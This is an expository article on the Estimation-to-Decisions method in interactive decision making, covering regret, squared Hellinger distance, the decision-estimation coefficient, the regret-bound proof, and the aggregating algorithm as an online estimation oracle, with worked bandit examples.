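# Estimation-to-Decisions: turning online estimation error into regret bounds

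## The decision problem, regret and estimation error

Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D) is a method for learning to act well in an unknown environment while acting in it. Foster, Kakade and colleagues introduced it in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) for problems ranging from choosing among a few options to reinforcement learning, where a program makes long chains of choices whose effects build on one another. In E2D, an estimator uses the data gathered so far to predict what each possible decision would lead to, and a decision rule uses that prediction to choose the next one. Almost any statistical procedure that can handle data arriving piece by piece can serve as the estimator, and the analysis of E2D turns a guarantee on the estimator's accuracy into a guarantee on the quality of the decisions.

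A doctor who treats a series of patients for the same illness learns how the chosen treatment worked on each patient, but not how the other treatments would have worked. A program that learns to label photographs, by contrast, receives the correct label whatever it guessed. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, single out the partial feedback the doctor gets as the feature that makes a problem interactive. The doctor's choices determine which data are collected, so each choice has to both help the current patient and provide information about the treatments, and these aims can conflict.

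### The protocol

Foster and colleagues call their general setting Decision Making with Structured Observations. The learner, which here means an algorithm, faces T rounds. Round t goes as follows:

1. The learner settles on a probability distribution pₜ over the set Π of available decisions and draws a decision πₜ from it.
2. The environment returns a reward rₜ, which is a number, and possibly some further observation oₜ.
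3. The learner adds the decision, the reward and the observation to its data.

The reward and observation come from a probability distribution that depends only on the decision. A *model* M assigns such a distribution, M(π), to every decision π. The learner does not know the true model, M*, but has a *model class* 𝓜, a set of candidate models that reflects prior knowledge of the problem. The class might contain every linear model of a certain kind, or every setting of a neural network's weights. The theory assumes *realizability*, meaning that M* is in 𝓜. This assumption is restrictive because nobody can check it directly, and a convenient class may contain only a good approximation to M*.

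A three-armed bandit is about the smallest interesting case. The decision set Π contains three decisions, such as three treatments. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, and the learner observes nothing else. A model is then a triple of recovery probabilities, and the largest model class contains all triples of numbers between 0 and 1. A learner with more prior knowledge can use a smaller class. Suppose earlier trials established that two of the treatments have recovery probability 1/2 and the third has 3/4, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The class then has three members, and evidence about one treatment is also evidence about the other two.

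An episodic Markov decision process also fits the protocol. Each round is one episode of H steps. At each step, the learner sees a state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The distributions of the reward and the new state depend only on the step, the current state and the action. The decision π is a policy, which specifies how to act in every state at every step. The reward rₜ is the sum of the rewards in the episode, and the observation oₜ is the trajectory, the full record of states, actions and rewards. A model specifies the transition probabilities and the reward distributions.

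Even with 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 2⁵⁰ policies that never randomize, roughly a million billion, so treating each one as a separate arm is infeasible. The observation makes learning feasible because a trajectory collected under one policy carries information about every other policy that passes through the same states and takes the same actions there.

### Regret

Write f*(π) for the mean reward of decision π under the true model, and π* for the decision with the highest mean reward. Regret is the expected reward that the learner gives up, over all T rounds, by not playing π* every time:

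Reg = Σₜ E[ f*(π*) − f*(πₜ) ],

where the sum runs over t = 1, …, T and the expectation is over the draw of πₜ from pₜ. For treatments with recovery rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, a learner that picks uniformly at random loses 0.133 recoveries per round on average, or 133 over 1,000 patients. The learner cannot compute this figure itself, because it does not know f*.

The formula uses mean rewards and ignores the randomness in individual outcomes. Foster and Rakhlin note that, for bandits, using realized rewards instead would change the total only by an amount of order √T.

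Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 throughout, so regret cannot exceed T. A bound is informative only if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. For a bandit with A unrelated arms, the best worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee is of order √(AT). Ignoring constants, this is about 173 for 3 arms and 10,000 rounds, compared with a maximum of 10,000.

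### Measuring how wrong an estimate is

To compare an estimated model with the true one at a given decision, the simplest measure is the *squared reward error*, the squared difference between the two mean rewards. It ignores everything about the distributions except their means. Standard E2D therefore uses the *squared Hellinger distance*, which compares two distributions P and Q outcome by outcome:

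D²(P, Q) = Σₓ ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )².

For continuous outcomes an integral over densities replaces the sum. The value is 0 when the distributions coincide and reaches its maximum of 2 when no outcome is possible under both. (Many textbooks put a factor of one half in front; Foster and colleagues leave it out.)

Suppose a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4 both give a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The squared difference between their mean rewards is (3/4 − 1/2)² = 0.0625. In their squared Hellinger distance, heads contributes (√0.5 − √0.75)² ≈ 0.025 and tails contributes (√0.5 − √0.25)² ≈ 0.043, for a total of about 0.068.

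The choice between squared reward error and squared Hellinger distance therefore hardly matters for coins, or for normally distributed rewards with variance 1, where the two measures agree up to a constant factor. But Foster and Rakhlin also describe a bandit in which they are very different. Every arm except the best pays a normally distributed reward with mean 1/2, and the best arm pays either 0 or 1, with mean 3/4. The squared reward error between a good and a bad arm is again 0.0625, but the squared Hellinger distance is 2. A learner that used only averages would need dozens of samples per arm to find the best one. A learner that uses the whole distribution needs one sample per arm, since a reward of exactly 0 or 1 identifies the best arm. This sensitivity to the distribution matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, because much of what the learner finds out comes from the trajectory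 rather than the total reward.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the squared reward error is never larger than the squared Hellinger distance. An estimate that is accurate in Hellinger distance therefore has accurate mean rewards too, but accurate mean rewards don't guarantee a small Hellinger distance. Hellinger accuracy is also harder to achieve. Foster, Golowich and colleagues (2022) therefore let the user choose the error measure in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*. The usual choice is squared reward error for bandits and squared Hellinger distance for reinforcement learning.

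Now let M̂ₜ be the estimate of the true model at the start of round t, computed from the data of the earlier rounds. The *cumulative estimation error* is

Est = Σₜ E[ D²( M*(πₜ), M̂ₜ(πₜ) ) ],

again with πₜ drawn from pₜ. Each estimate faces a fresh test in the round after the data that produced it, so an estimator cannot score well by memorizing the past.

Because the decision in this formula is drawn from pₜ, **estimation error counts only at the decisions the learner might play, weighted by the probability of playing them.** For example, if the learner plays arm 1 with probability 0.98 and arms 2 and 3 with probability 0.01 each, and it estimates the mean of arm 3 as 0.25 when the true mean is 0.75, the squared error at arm 3 is 0.25. That error adds only 0.0025 to the round's total, and it would add nothing if the learner never played arm 3.

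This weighting is unavoidable because no estimator can guarantee accuracy about decisions on which it has no data, at least when the arms are unrelated. The weighting also makes a low estimation error much less reassuring than it sounds.

### Why a good estimate is not enough

The greedy rule treats the current estimate as true and plays the decision that looks best. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with only two arms where this rule fails. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so arm 2 is better on average. The learner tries each arm once, estimates each arm's mean by its average reward so far, and from then on plays the arm with the higher current estimate.

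With probability 1/4, the single trial of arm 2 gives a reward of 0. The estimates are then 1/2 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2, which is the wrong order, so the learner plays arm 1. Playing arm 1 gives no new data about arm 2, so the estimate for arm 2 stays at 0 and the learner plays arm 1 in every later round. Each of these rounds adds 1/4 to the regret, for a total of about 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. Since this happens with probability 1/4, expected regret over T rounds is at least about T/16.

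The estimation error is zero from the third round on, because the estimate for arm 1 is exact and the estimate for arm 2, which is off by 3/4, has zero weight in the error.

The result is the same when arm 1 is noisy. Suppose arm 1 is a fair coin whose first toss gives a reward of 1, while the first trial of arm 2 gives 0, which happens with probability 1/8. Arm 1's average then stays above 0, so the learner keeps choosing it. After n plays, the expected squared error of that average is 1/(4n), which goes to zero as n grows. Over 10,000 rounds, these errors add up to roughly 2.4 on the greedy plays, but regret is again about 2,500.

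A short decomposition locates the fault. Let f̂ be the estimated mean rewards and π̂ the decision that maximizes them. Then

f*(π*) − f*(π̂) = [ f*(π*) − f̂(π*) ] + [ f̂(π*) − f̂(π̂) ] + [ f̂(π̂) − f*(π̂) ].

The first bracket is the amount by which the estimate undervalues the best decision. The second is never positive, because π̂ maximizes f̂. The third is the amount by which the estimate overvalues the decision the learner plays. In the example with the noiseless arm, the three brackets are 3/4, −1/2 and 0, which sum to the loss of 1/4. Under greedy play, a small estimation error keeps the third bracket small but does not limit the first. The greedy learner plays overvalued arms and corrects their estimates from the resulting data, but it may never play an undervalued arm, so that arm's estimate can stay too low indefinitely.

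The same greedy rule would do well if the learner saw the rewards of both arms in every round. With partial feedback it can fail, and a better estimator cannot fix this because the missing data were never collected.

A crude repair is to play a uniformly random arm with some small probability ε and the greedy arm otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and two arms, the learner always plays arm 2 with probability at least 0.05. Estimating its mean as 0 now adds 0.05 × 9/16 ≈ 0.028 to the estimation error in each round, so an estimator whose total error stays below 10 could make that mistake for at most about 355 rounds. This connects estimation error to regret. But the random plays continue after the learner has identified the better arm, and they add 0.0125 to the regret per round for as long as ε stays fixed. Foster and Rakhlin show that with ε tuned to the number of rounds T, regret grows like T^(2/3).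 This is sublinear but worse than the achievable √T, because the rule explores plainly bad arms as often as arms that might be good.

### The aim: a reduction

A better rule should make the same connection at a lower price. Given an estimate M̂, it should produce a distribution p over decisions such that, whichever model in the class is the true one,

E[ f*(π*) − f*(π) ] ≤ c + γ · E[ D²( M*(π), M̂(π) ) ],

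with π drawn from p on both sides. Here γ > 0 is a parameter that the user sets and c is a number that should be small. A round in which the learner loses much more than c is then necessarily a round in which the estimate was wrong about something the learner was likely to play, and so a round that yields useful data. Summing over all rounds gives

Reg ≤ c · T + γ · Est.

The greedy rule cannot achieve this. In the two-armed example, the loss is 1/4 while the error term is zero, so c must be at least 1/4 however large γ is, and the bound is linear in T. E2D instead chooses the distribution with the smallest possible c. Foster and colleagues call this minimum the decision-estimation coefficient.

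E2D is a reduction from decision making to estimation, meaning that it uses a solution to the second problem to solve the first. It works with any estimation method, and the resulting regret bound depends on that method only through Est. The estimator does not need to handle exploration, but it must stay accurate on data that the learner's own shifting choices generate, which is harder than staying accurate on a fixed random sample.

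Abe and Long (1999), in *Associative Reinforcement Learning Using Linear Probabilistic Concepts*, proposed an early version of this idea, a rule that converts estimated scores into probabilities of choosing each action, for linear problems in which the learner sees a description of each case before it chooses. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, observed that later researchers had largely forgotten these techniques. They showed that the rule works with any online regression method and any class of reward functions, and named the resulting algorithm SquareCB. The 2021 paper replaced the explicit rule with an optimization problem that applies to every model class, including those for reinforcement learning.

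## The minimax decision rule and its regret bound

E2D takes three inputs: a model class 𝓜, an exploration parameter γ > 0 and an online estimation oracle, the technical name for the estimator. Foster and colleagues describe two versions of the algorithm. The simpler one, Option I, is enough for nearly all of their applications. (Option II first removes the models that past data contradict, and is mainly of theoretical interest.) Round t of Option I has four steps:

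1. The oracle takes the decisions, rewards and observations of rounds 1 to t − 1 and returns an estimate M̂ₜ.
2. The learner solves a minimax problem that contains M̂ₜ. The solution is a probability distribution pₜ over decisions.
3. The learner draws the decision πₜ from pₜ.
4. The learner observes the reward rₜ and the observation oₜ and passes them to the oracle.

All exploration comes from step 2. Certainty equivalence in control engineering similarly separates estimation from decision making, but its decision rule is greedy.

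### The game in step 2

For a model M, let f_M(π) be the mean reward of decision π under M, and let π_M be the decision with the highest mean reward under M. Given a reference model M̄, the learner solves

dec_γ(𝓜, M̄) = min over p, max over M in 𝓜, of E[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) − γ · D²( M(π), M̄(π) ) ],

with π drawn from p. In the algorithm, the reference model is the estimate M̂ₜ. The value of the problem is the *decision-estimation coefficient*, or DEC.

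The formula describes a two-player game. The learner first picks the distribution p. An adversary then sees p and picks a model M from the class to make the expression in brackets as large as possible. This adversary exists only in the calculation, where it represents the learner's ignorance of the true model.

The difference f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) is the regret of playing π if M is the true model. The term with γ subtracts γ for each unit of squared Hellinger distance between M and the reference model M̄ at π. The adversary therefore does best with models under which p has high regret but which predict almost the same data as M̄ at the decisions the learner is likely to play. The true model in the two-armed example was one of these for the greedy learner.

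The learner favors decisions that look good under the reference model M̄, even though M̄ appears only in the distance term. If M̄ belongs to the class, the adversary can choose M = M̄, which makes the distance term zero and leaves the full regret of p under M̄. The worst-case value of any distribution is therefore at least its regret under M̄, so the learner's expected regret *according to the estimate* is at most the DEC. The learner explores because of the other models in the class.

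The parameter γ sets the weight of information relative to regret. When γ is small, the adversary can move far from the reference model with little penalty, so the learner has to hedge against the whole class. When γ is large, even a small probability of playing an informative decision makes the penalty for most alternative models too large for the adversary to choose them, so the learner can put nearly all its probability on the decisions that look best. Raising γ never raises the DEC, but it increases the weight on estimation error in the regret bound.

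In this definition, information enters as a soft penalty. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023) call this the offset form in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, to distinguish it from their later version, which puts a hard limit on the distance. The two versions are not equivalent in general.

### Past data and future information

The distance term gives the learner an exploration bonus. Between two distributions with the same worst-case regret, it favors the one that would better separate the alternatives from the estimate. The older upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods are also based on bonuses, but theirs have a different origin.

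Foster and Rakhlin describe a general form of UCB for bandits. The algorithm keeps every reward function whose squared error on the past data is close to that of the best fit. It scores each decision by the highest mean reward any remaining function assigns to it, and plays the decision with the highest score. A decision's bonus is the gap between this optimistic score and the best-fitting estimate. The bonus is large where past data leave the decision's own reward uncertain, and shrinks as data accumulate.

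E2D assigns a bonus to each pair of a decision and an alternative model, based on what the next observation would reveal. The bonus counts information about any part of the problem, including the rewards of other decisions. E2D can therefore give a large bonus to a decision whose reward is already known exactly, which would get no bonus from UCB, if its observation helps identify the best arm.

Option I also uses past data only through the estimate. If the oracle returns the same model in round 10 and in round 10,000, the learner plays the same distribution in both, even though by round 10,000 the data may have ruled out most of the models the adversary can still pick. UCB, by contrast, explores less as its set of plausible functions shrinks.

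Foster and Rakhlin connect the two approaches by restricting the adversary in the game to functions in UCB's confidence set. They show that UCB's choice then guarantees a value no larger than the gap between the highest and lowest rewards these functions assign to the chosen decision, even with γ = 0. UCB does not minimize the value over distributions, but for a bandit with A arms these gaps sum to only √(AT) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

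### A decision that pays nothing and reveals everything

A small example shows what the forward-looking bonus can achieve. Each of A ordinary arms gives a reward of 0 or 1. Under the reference model M̄, every arm has mean reward 1/2. Under the alternative model Mᵢ, arm i has mean reward 1/2 + Δ and the others still have mean reward 1/2. The model class consists of M̄ and the A alternatives. One extra decision always gives reward 0, but its observation identifies the true model. Since no observation is possible under two different models, the squared Hellinger distance between any two of them at this decision is 2, the maximum.

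Suppose the learner plays the revealing decision with probability q and an ordinary arm, say arm 1, otherwise. The adversary has two kinds of reply.

If it picks M̄, all the ordinary arms are optimal, so the learner loses only when it plays the revealing decision. The regret is q/2 and the distance is zero, so the value is q/2.

If it picks an alternative Mᵢ, the best mean reward is 1/2 + Δ. The learner loses at most Δ on an ordinary arm and exactly 1/2 + Δ on the revealing decision, so its expected loss is at most Δ + q/2. The distance term subtracts at least 2γq, so the value is at most Δ + q/2 − 2γq.

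With q = Δ/(2γ), the terms Δ and 2γq cancel, and both replies give a value of at most q/2 = Δ/(4γ). For Δ = 0.2 and γ = 10, the learner plays the revealing decision with probability 0.01, and the value is at most 0.005. The number of arms does not appear in this calculation.

Without the revealing decision, the number of arms matters a great deal. An ordinary arm distinguishes only one alternative from the reference model, so the learner can do no better than explore all A arms uniformly. For the same Δ and γ and 1,000 arms, the value is about 0.199, almost the whole gap of 0.2. Foster and colleagues show that an adversary who can also choose Δ can force a value of at least A/(48γ) in this kind of bandit, provided γ is at least A/3. They also prove, more generally, that coarsening the observations, for example by deleting the name of the true model, never lowers the DEC, and that adding observations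 unrelated to the model leaves it unchanged.

The revealing decision is not optimal under any model in the class, so many standard algorithms would never play it. Posterior sampling draws a model according to its probability given the data and plays the best decision for that model. UCB also plays only decisions that are optimal under some plausible function. If the decision it chooses gets its score from a plausible function f, no other decision can have a higher mean reward under f, because that other decision would then have a higher score.

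Foster and Rakhlin give a version of this problem, adapted partly from Jun and Zhang's *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (2020), in which the rewards themselves carry the information. There are A ordinary arms and log₂(A) "cheating" decisions. Each cheating decision has an average reward of 0 or −1, depending on one binary digit of the best arm's index, so 10 of them are enough to identify the best of 1,024 arms. A learner that plays each cheating decision a few times and then commits to the arm they identify has regret of order log A, up to a smaller factor, regardless of the number of rounds. UCB does not use the cheating decisions and has regret of order √(AT).

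For this problem, Foster and Rakhlin have the learner play a random cheating decision with probability ε = 2 log₂(A)/γ and otherwise play the best arm under the estimate. If an alternative model has the same best arm as the estimate, the learner incurs regret only when it plays a cheating decision. If the best arms differ, their binary codes differ in at least one digit, and a random cheating decision tests that digit with probability at least 1/log₂(A). The resulting value is of order log₂(A)/γ, compared with A/γ when only the arms are available.

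The 0.005 in the smaller game applies to one reference model and one round, so it does not bound total regret. For example, when the estimate is M₃, the learner should play arm 3 instead of arm 1. With q = 0.01, it then loses 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 per round if M₃ is true, which is also the value of the game for that distribution. Total regret depends on the game's value in every round and on how long the estimates stay wrong.

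### The proof

The regret bound needs only one algebraic step and the definition of the DEC. For round t, write

regₜ = E[ f*(π*) − f*(πₜ) ] and errₜ = E[ D²( M*(πₜ), M̂ₜ(πₜ) ) ],

where πₜ is drawn from pₜ. Summed over the T rounds, these give Reg and Est. Subtracting γ · errₜ in every round and adding the total back gives

Reg = Σₜ ( regₜ − γ · errₜ ) + γ · Est.

The expression in parentheses is the learner's objective in round t, evaluated at its chosen distribution pₜ and at the true model M*. Realizability says that M* is in 𝓜, so the adversary could have picked it. The expression is therefore at most the maximum over all M in 𝓜:

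regₜ − γ · errₜ ≤ max over M in 𝓜 of E[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(πₜ) − γ · D²( M(πₜ), M̂ₜ(πₜ) ) ].

Since the learner chose pₜ to make this maximum as small as possible, the right-hand side equals dec_γ(𝓜, M̂ₜ). Summing over the rounds gives

Reg ≤ Σₜ dec_γ(𝓜, M̂ₜ) + γ · Est ≤ T · dec_γ(𝓜) + γ · Est,

where dec_γ(𝓜) is the largest DEC over all the reference models that the oracle might return.

The argument uses realizability once and the choice of pₜ once. It assumes nothing about how the oracle works, and the inequality holds for every sequence of data. Probability is needed only to bound Est. For a finite class, standard oracles keep Est to the order of log |𝓜| with high probability.

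The maximum over reference models has to include mixtures, because many oracles return a weighted average of models, which usually lies outside 𝓜. In the game with the revealing decision, under an equal mixture of M₁ and M₂, that decision returns 1 or 2 with equal probability. The mixture's squared Hellinger distance from M₁ at the revealing decision is 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59 instead of 2, so the learner has to play that decision about 3.4 times as often. The same frequency is enough for every other mixture, because at most one model can have a weight above one half, and the learner can protect itself against that model by playing that model's best arm. The DEC of the whole class is therefore of order Δ/γ, regardless of the number of arms. Foster and Rakhlin show that, for finite classes, allowing arbitrary reference models beyond the mixtures raises the DEC by no more than dividing γ by 4 would.

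The same game also shows how the regret splits into the value of the game and a term for estimation error. Suppose M₃ is true, Δ = 0.2 and γ = 10, and the oracle returns M̄ until the learner first plays the revealing decision and M₃ from then on. In the first phase, the learner plays arm 1 with probability 0.99 and the revealing decision with probability 0.01, and loses 0.205 per round on average. Arm 1 behaves the same under M̄ and M₃, so the estimation error comes only from the revealing decision and is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 per round. The loss equals the value of the game plus γ times the error, since 0.205 = 0.005 + 10 × 0.02.

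The first phase lasts 100 rounds on average and contributes 20.5 to the regret, of which 20 is the term γ · Est. After that, the estimate is exact, but the learner still plays the revealing decision 1% of the time, which adds 0.007 to the regret per round. Over 10,000 rounds, total regret is about 90, and roughly 69 of this comes from playing the revealing decision when it gives the learner no new information.

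### Balancing the two terms

A larger γ lowers the first term of the bound, T · dec_γ(𝓜), and raises the second, γ · Est. In many problems, the DEC is at most C/γ, where C measures how much exploration the class requires. The bound is then

Reg ≤ C · T/γ + γ · Est.

The two terms are equal at γ = √(C · T/Est), and the bound becomes 2√(C · T · Est). For example, with C = 3, T = 10,000 and Est = 10, γ is about 55 and the bound is about 1,095. The learner cannot observe Est, so in practice it would use a known upper limit on Est, and it may need to adjust γ during the run.

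The constant C is of order A for A unrelated arms and of order log₂(A) with the cheating decisions. If the learner sees the rewards of all arms in every round, C no longer depends on A. Foster and Rakhlin prove this using the greedy rule. With full feedback, every decision reveals the difference between two models equally well, so the learner has no reason to play a decision that looks worse.

Some problems have a DEC that shrinks more slowly. If it is of order γ^(−ρ) with ρ below 1, then balancing the terms gives regret of order

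T^(1/(1+ρ)) · Est^(ρ/(1+ρ)).

This happens when the decisions form a continuum and the learner knows only that nearby decisions have similar rewards. Foster and Rakhlin consider reward functions whose values at any two decisions differ by no more than the distance between them. In a decision space of dimension d, the DEC is of order γ^(−1/(d+1)), and regret grows like T^((d+1)/(d+2)), ignoring Est. No algorithm can improve on that rate. For choosing a dose on a line (d = 1), the rate is T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 464, compared with 100 for √T. With ten dimensions, it is about 4,640, nearly half of the maximum possible regret. Foster and colleagues also show that if the DEC shrinks more slowly than every power of 1/γ, then under mild conditions no algorithm can keep regret below T^p for any p < 1.

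The DEC can also be zero, as in the earlier bandit where a reward of exactly 0 or 1 identifies the best arm. Suppose the reference model gives every arm a normally distributed reward with mean 1/2. If the learner plays all A arms uniformly, its regret is at most 1/4 and the distance term is 2γ/A, so the DEC for this reference model is zero once γ reaches A/8. Setting γ to order A then gives a regret bound of order A · Est, with no factor of T.

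The game with the revealing decision shows a weakness in the bound. The learner's regret there is roughly 0.07 · T/γ + 2γ, which for 10,000 rounds is smallest when γ is about 19, giving a total of about 75. A learner that played the revealing decision once and then committed to arm 3 would have a regret of 0.7. With the cheating decisions, too, the bound for E2D grows like √T, although regret that does not grow with T is possible. Foster and Rakhlin report that a later refinement of E2D closes this gap. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) makes the broader point that a loose bound can worsen E2D's actual performance as well as its guarantee, because E2D chooses its decisions by minimizing that bound.

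### Approximate solutions

The proof uses the optimality of pₜ only to replace the adversary's maximum with the DEC. If the learner instead uses a distribution for which somebody has proved that the maximum is at most some number g(M̂ₜ), the rest of the argument goes through:

Reg ≤ Σₜ g(M̂ₜ) + γ · Est.

Foster and colleagues say such a distribution *certifies* an upper bound on the DEC. A numerical solver that comes within 0.001 of the optimum in every round adds at most 0.001 · T to the regret bound, or 10 over 10,000 rounds.

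This makes the method much easier to use. A minimax problem over all distributions on a large decision set and all models in a large class may be very hard to solve, but the learner can instead use any explicit formula with a proven guarantee. Two examples are inverse gap weighting, which SquareCB uses, and the rule with q = Δ/(2γ). The second isn't quite optimal, because spreading the remaining probability over all the ordinary arms would lower the value slightly.

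### Other measures of error

Nothing in the proof depends on the special properties of squared Hellinger distance. The user can replace it with any nonnegative measure D of the difference between two models at a decision, as long as the game and the estimation error use the same one. Foster and colleagues prove that

Reg ≤ T · dec_γ^D(𝓜) + γ · Est_D,

where the superscript and subscript mark the quantities that now use D.

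A more lenient measure makes estimation easier, but it also penalizes the adversary less for moving away from the reference model, so it can raise the DEC. With squared reward error, the oracle only has to learn mean rewards. Suppose a class combines 10 possible mean-reward functions with 1,000 possible noise shapes, for 10,000 models in all. The estimation error is then of order log 10 ≈ 2.3 for squared reward error and log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 for squared Hellinger distance. However, when mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, the DEC is at least as large with squared reward error as with squared Hellinger distance.

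Using squared reward error does little harm when the arms are unrelated, since the noise usually carries no information about which arm is best. But the method fails in the game with the revealing decision. That decision has reward 0 under every model, so its squared reward error is always zero, and the rule gives no weight to the observation that identifies the true model. With Δ = 0.2, γ = 10 and 1,000 arms, the value goes back up from 0.005 to about 0.199.

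Foster and Rakhlin give two reasons for using squared Hellinger distance as the default. First, oracles that predict outcome probabilities well under logarithmic loss also keep this distance small. Second, when the distance is small, no statistical test can reliably tell the two distributions apart, which makes the DEC useful for proving lower bounds. The drawback is that estimation is difficult in large problems. Reinforcement learning algorithms often estimate only the long-run value of actions and do not model how the environment moves from state to state. Foster and colleagues (2022) found that the obvious error measures for value estimates make the DEC too large to be useful, and they changed the estimation method to avoid this.

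### Randomized estimates

The oracle may return a probability distribution ν over models instead of a single estimate. The distance term in both the game and the estimation error then becomes an average over ν, and the same proof gives a bound of the same form.

Choosing a model at random differs from merging the models into one mixture. In the game with the revealing decision, the equal mixture of M₁ and M₂ is at squared Hellinger distance 0.59 from M₁. A random choice between M₁ and M₂ is at distance 0 half of the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. With the random choice, the adversary's penalty for picking M₁ is larger, so the value of the game is lower, but the oracle's measured error is higher if M₁ is the truth.

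For squared Hellinger distance, these effects nearly cancel. Foster and colleagues cite a result that the DEC at γ with any single reference model is at most the largest DEC at γ/4 with randomized estimates, so randomization can improve the regret bound only by a constant factor. It can still reduce computation, because the minimax problem is sometimes easier to solve for a distribution over models in the class than for a mixture that lies outside it.

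## The online estimation oracle

The regret bound for E2D is useful only if an oracle can keep the estimation error Est small, even though the learner's decisions determine which data arrive. The standard oracles are online learning methods with guarantees that hold for every sequence of data.

### Logarithmic loss

Write yₜ for everything the learner observes in round t, the reward and the observation together, and M(y | π) for the probability that model M assigns to y after decision π. (For continuous outcomes this is a density.) The *logarithmic loss* of M in round t is

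ℓₜ(M) = log( 1 / M(yₜ | πₜ) ),

with the natural logarithm. A model that gave the actual outcome probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and a model that gave it probability 0.3 has a loss of 1.20. If the model ruled the outcome out, the loss is infinite.

In *online density estimation*, the oracle outputs an estimate M̂ₜ from the data of the earlier rounds, and then incurs the loss ℓₜ(M̂ₜ) on the new outcome. Its *log-loss regret* is the gap to the best single model in hindsight:

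Reg_log = Σₜ ℓₜ(M̂ₜ) − min over M in 𝓜 of Σₜ ℓₜ(M).

This measures the quality of predictions and is separate from the learner's regret, which measures lost reward.

### The aggregating algorithm

For a finite class, Vovk's aggregating algorithm gives every model a weight and works as follows:

1. Before the first round, every model has weight 1/|𝓜|.
2. In round t, the oracle outputs the weighted average of the models, M̂ₜ(y | π) = Σ qₜ(M) · M(y | π), where qₜ(M) is the current weight of M.
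3. After the learner plays πₜ and observes yₜ, the oracle multiplies the weight of each model by M(yₜ | πₜ), the probability that the model gave to this outcome.
4. The oracle divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

Steps 3 and 4 are Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, but the guarantee holds even if the true model was not drawn from that prior.

Of the three treatments, one has recovery probability 3/4 and the other two have 1/2. The class has three models, M₁, M₂ and M₃, and treatment i is the best one in Mᵢ. Suppose the learner tries treatment 1, then 2, then 1 again, and only the second patient fails to recover.

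| Round | Treatment | Outcome | Probability the estimate gave it | Weights of M₁, M₂, M₃ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | recovery | 7/12 | 3/7, 2/7, 2/7 |
| 2 | 2 | no recovery | 3/7 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | recovery | 5/8 | 3/5, 2/15, 4/15 |

In round 1, for instance, the estimate is 7/12, the average of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2. The recovery then multiplies the weight of M₁ by 3/4 and the weights of the other two by 1/2. The failure in round 2 counts against M₂, so the weight of M₃ rises relative to that of M₂ even though the learner has not yet tried treatment 3.

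The proof that log-loss regret is at most log |𝓜| takes a few lines. Let Lₜ(M) be the product of the probabilities that M gave to the first t outcomes, with L₀(M) = 1. The weight of M in round t is Lₜ₋₁(M) divided by the sum of Lₜ₋₁ over all models, so

M̂ₜ(yₜ | πₜ) = Σ_M Lₜ(M) / Σ_M Lₜ₋₁(M).

When these fractions are multiplied together for all T rounds, each numerator cancels the next denominator. What remains is

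Πₜ M̂ₜ(yₜ | πₜ) = (1/|𝓜|) · Σ_M L_T(M) ≥ (1/|𝓜|) · max over M of L_T(M).

Taking the logarithm of the reciprocal of both sides gives Reg_log ≤ log |𝓜|. In the example, the estimates gave the three outcomes a joint probability of 7/12 × 3/7 × 5/8 = 5/32, and the best model, M₁, gave them 9/32. The log-loss regret is log(9/5) ≈ 0.59, below the limit of log 3 ≈ 1.10. The limit does not grow with the number of rounds, and it grows slowly with the size of the class, reaching 13.8 for a million models.

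### From log loss to Hellinger error

By realizability, M* is in the class, so the oracle's total loss exceeds that of M* by at most log |𝓜|. In a single round, the outcome comes from M*(πₜ), and the expected excess loss of the estimate is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true distribution P and the estimated distribution Q, the average of log(P/Q) under P. This divergence is never smaller than the squared Hellinger distance. Since log x ≤ x − 1,

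log(P/Q) = −2 log √(Q/P) ≥ 2 − 2√(Q/P),

and the average of the right-hand side under P is 2 − 2 Σ √(PQ), which is D²(P, Q) with the square multiplied out. Summing over the rounds gives

E[Est] ≤ E[Reg_log] ≤ log |𝓜|.

Foster and colleagues also prove a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

Est ≤ log |𝓜| + 2 log(1/δ).

The proof uses half the excess loss, Xₜ = ½( ℓₜ(M̂ₜ) − ℓₜ(M*) ). Given the earlier rounds, the expected value of e^(−Xₜ) is 1 − errₜ/2, where errₜ is the round's expected squared Hellinger error. Dividing each e^(−Xₜ) by this expected value and multiplying the results over all rounds gives a random quantity with mean 1. By Markov's inequality, this quantity exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and using −log(1 − x) ≥ x gives the bound. For 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, the bound is 6.9 + 9.2 = 16.1.

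The oracle only has to be accurate about what the learner observes. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies E2D to problems in which the learner sees neither the outcome nor its own loss. In one example, a service answers each question with a cheap language model or pays for a stronger one, and only a call to the stronger model shows whether the cheap model's answer was right. The oracle estimates the probability that the cheap model is right, but the estimation error depends only on the distributions of the feedback. When the service uses the cheap model's answer, it receives the same blank feedback whether the answer is right or wrong, so that round adds nothing to the error. The aggregating algorithm again keeps the total estimation error on the order of the logarithm of the class size.

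### Estimates outside the class

After the third round of the example, the estimated recovery probabilities are 0.65, 0.533 and 0.567. No model in the class has these values, since every model has one treatment at 0.75 and two at 0.5. The estimate is a mixture of the models, so it stays outside the class as long as at least two models have positive weight.

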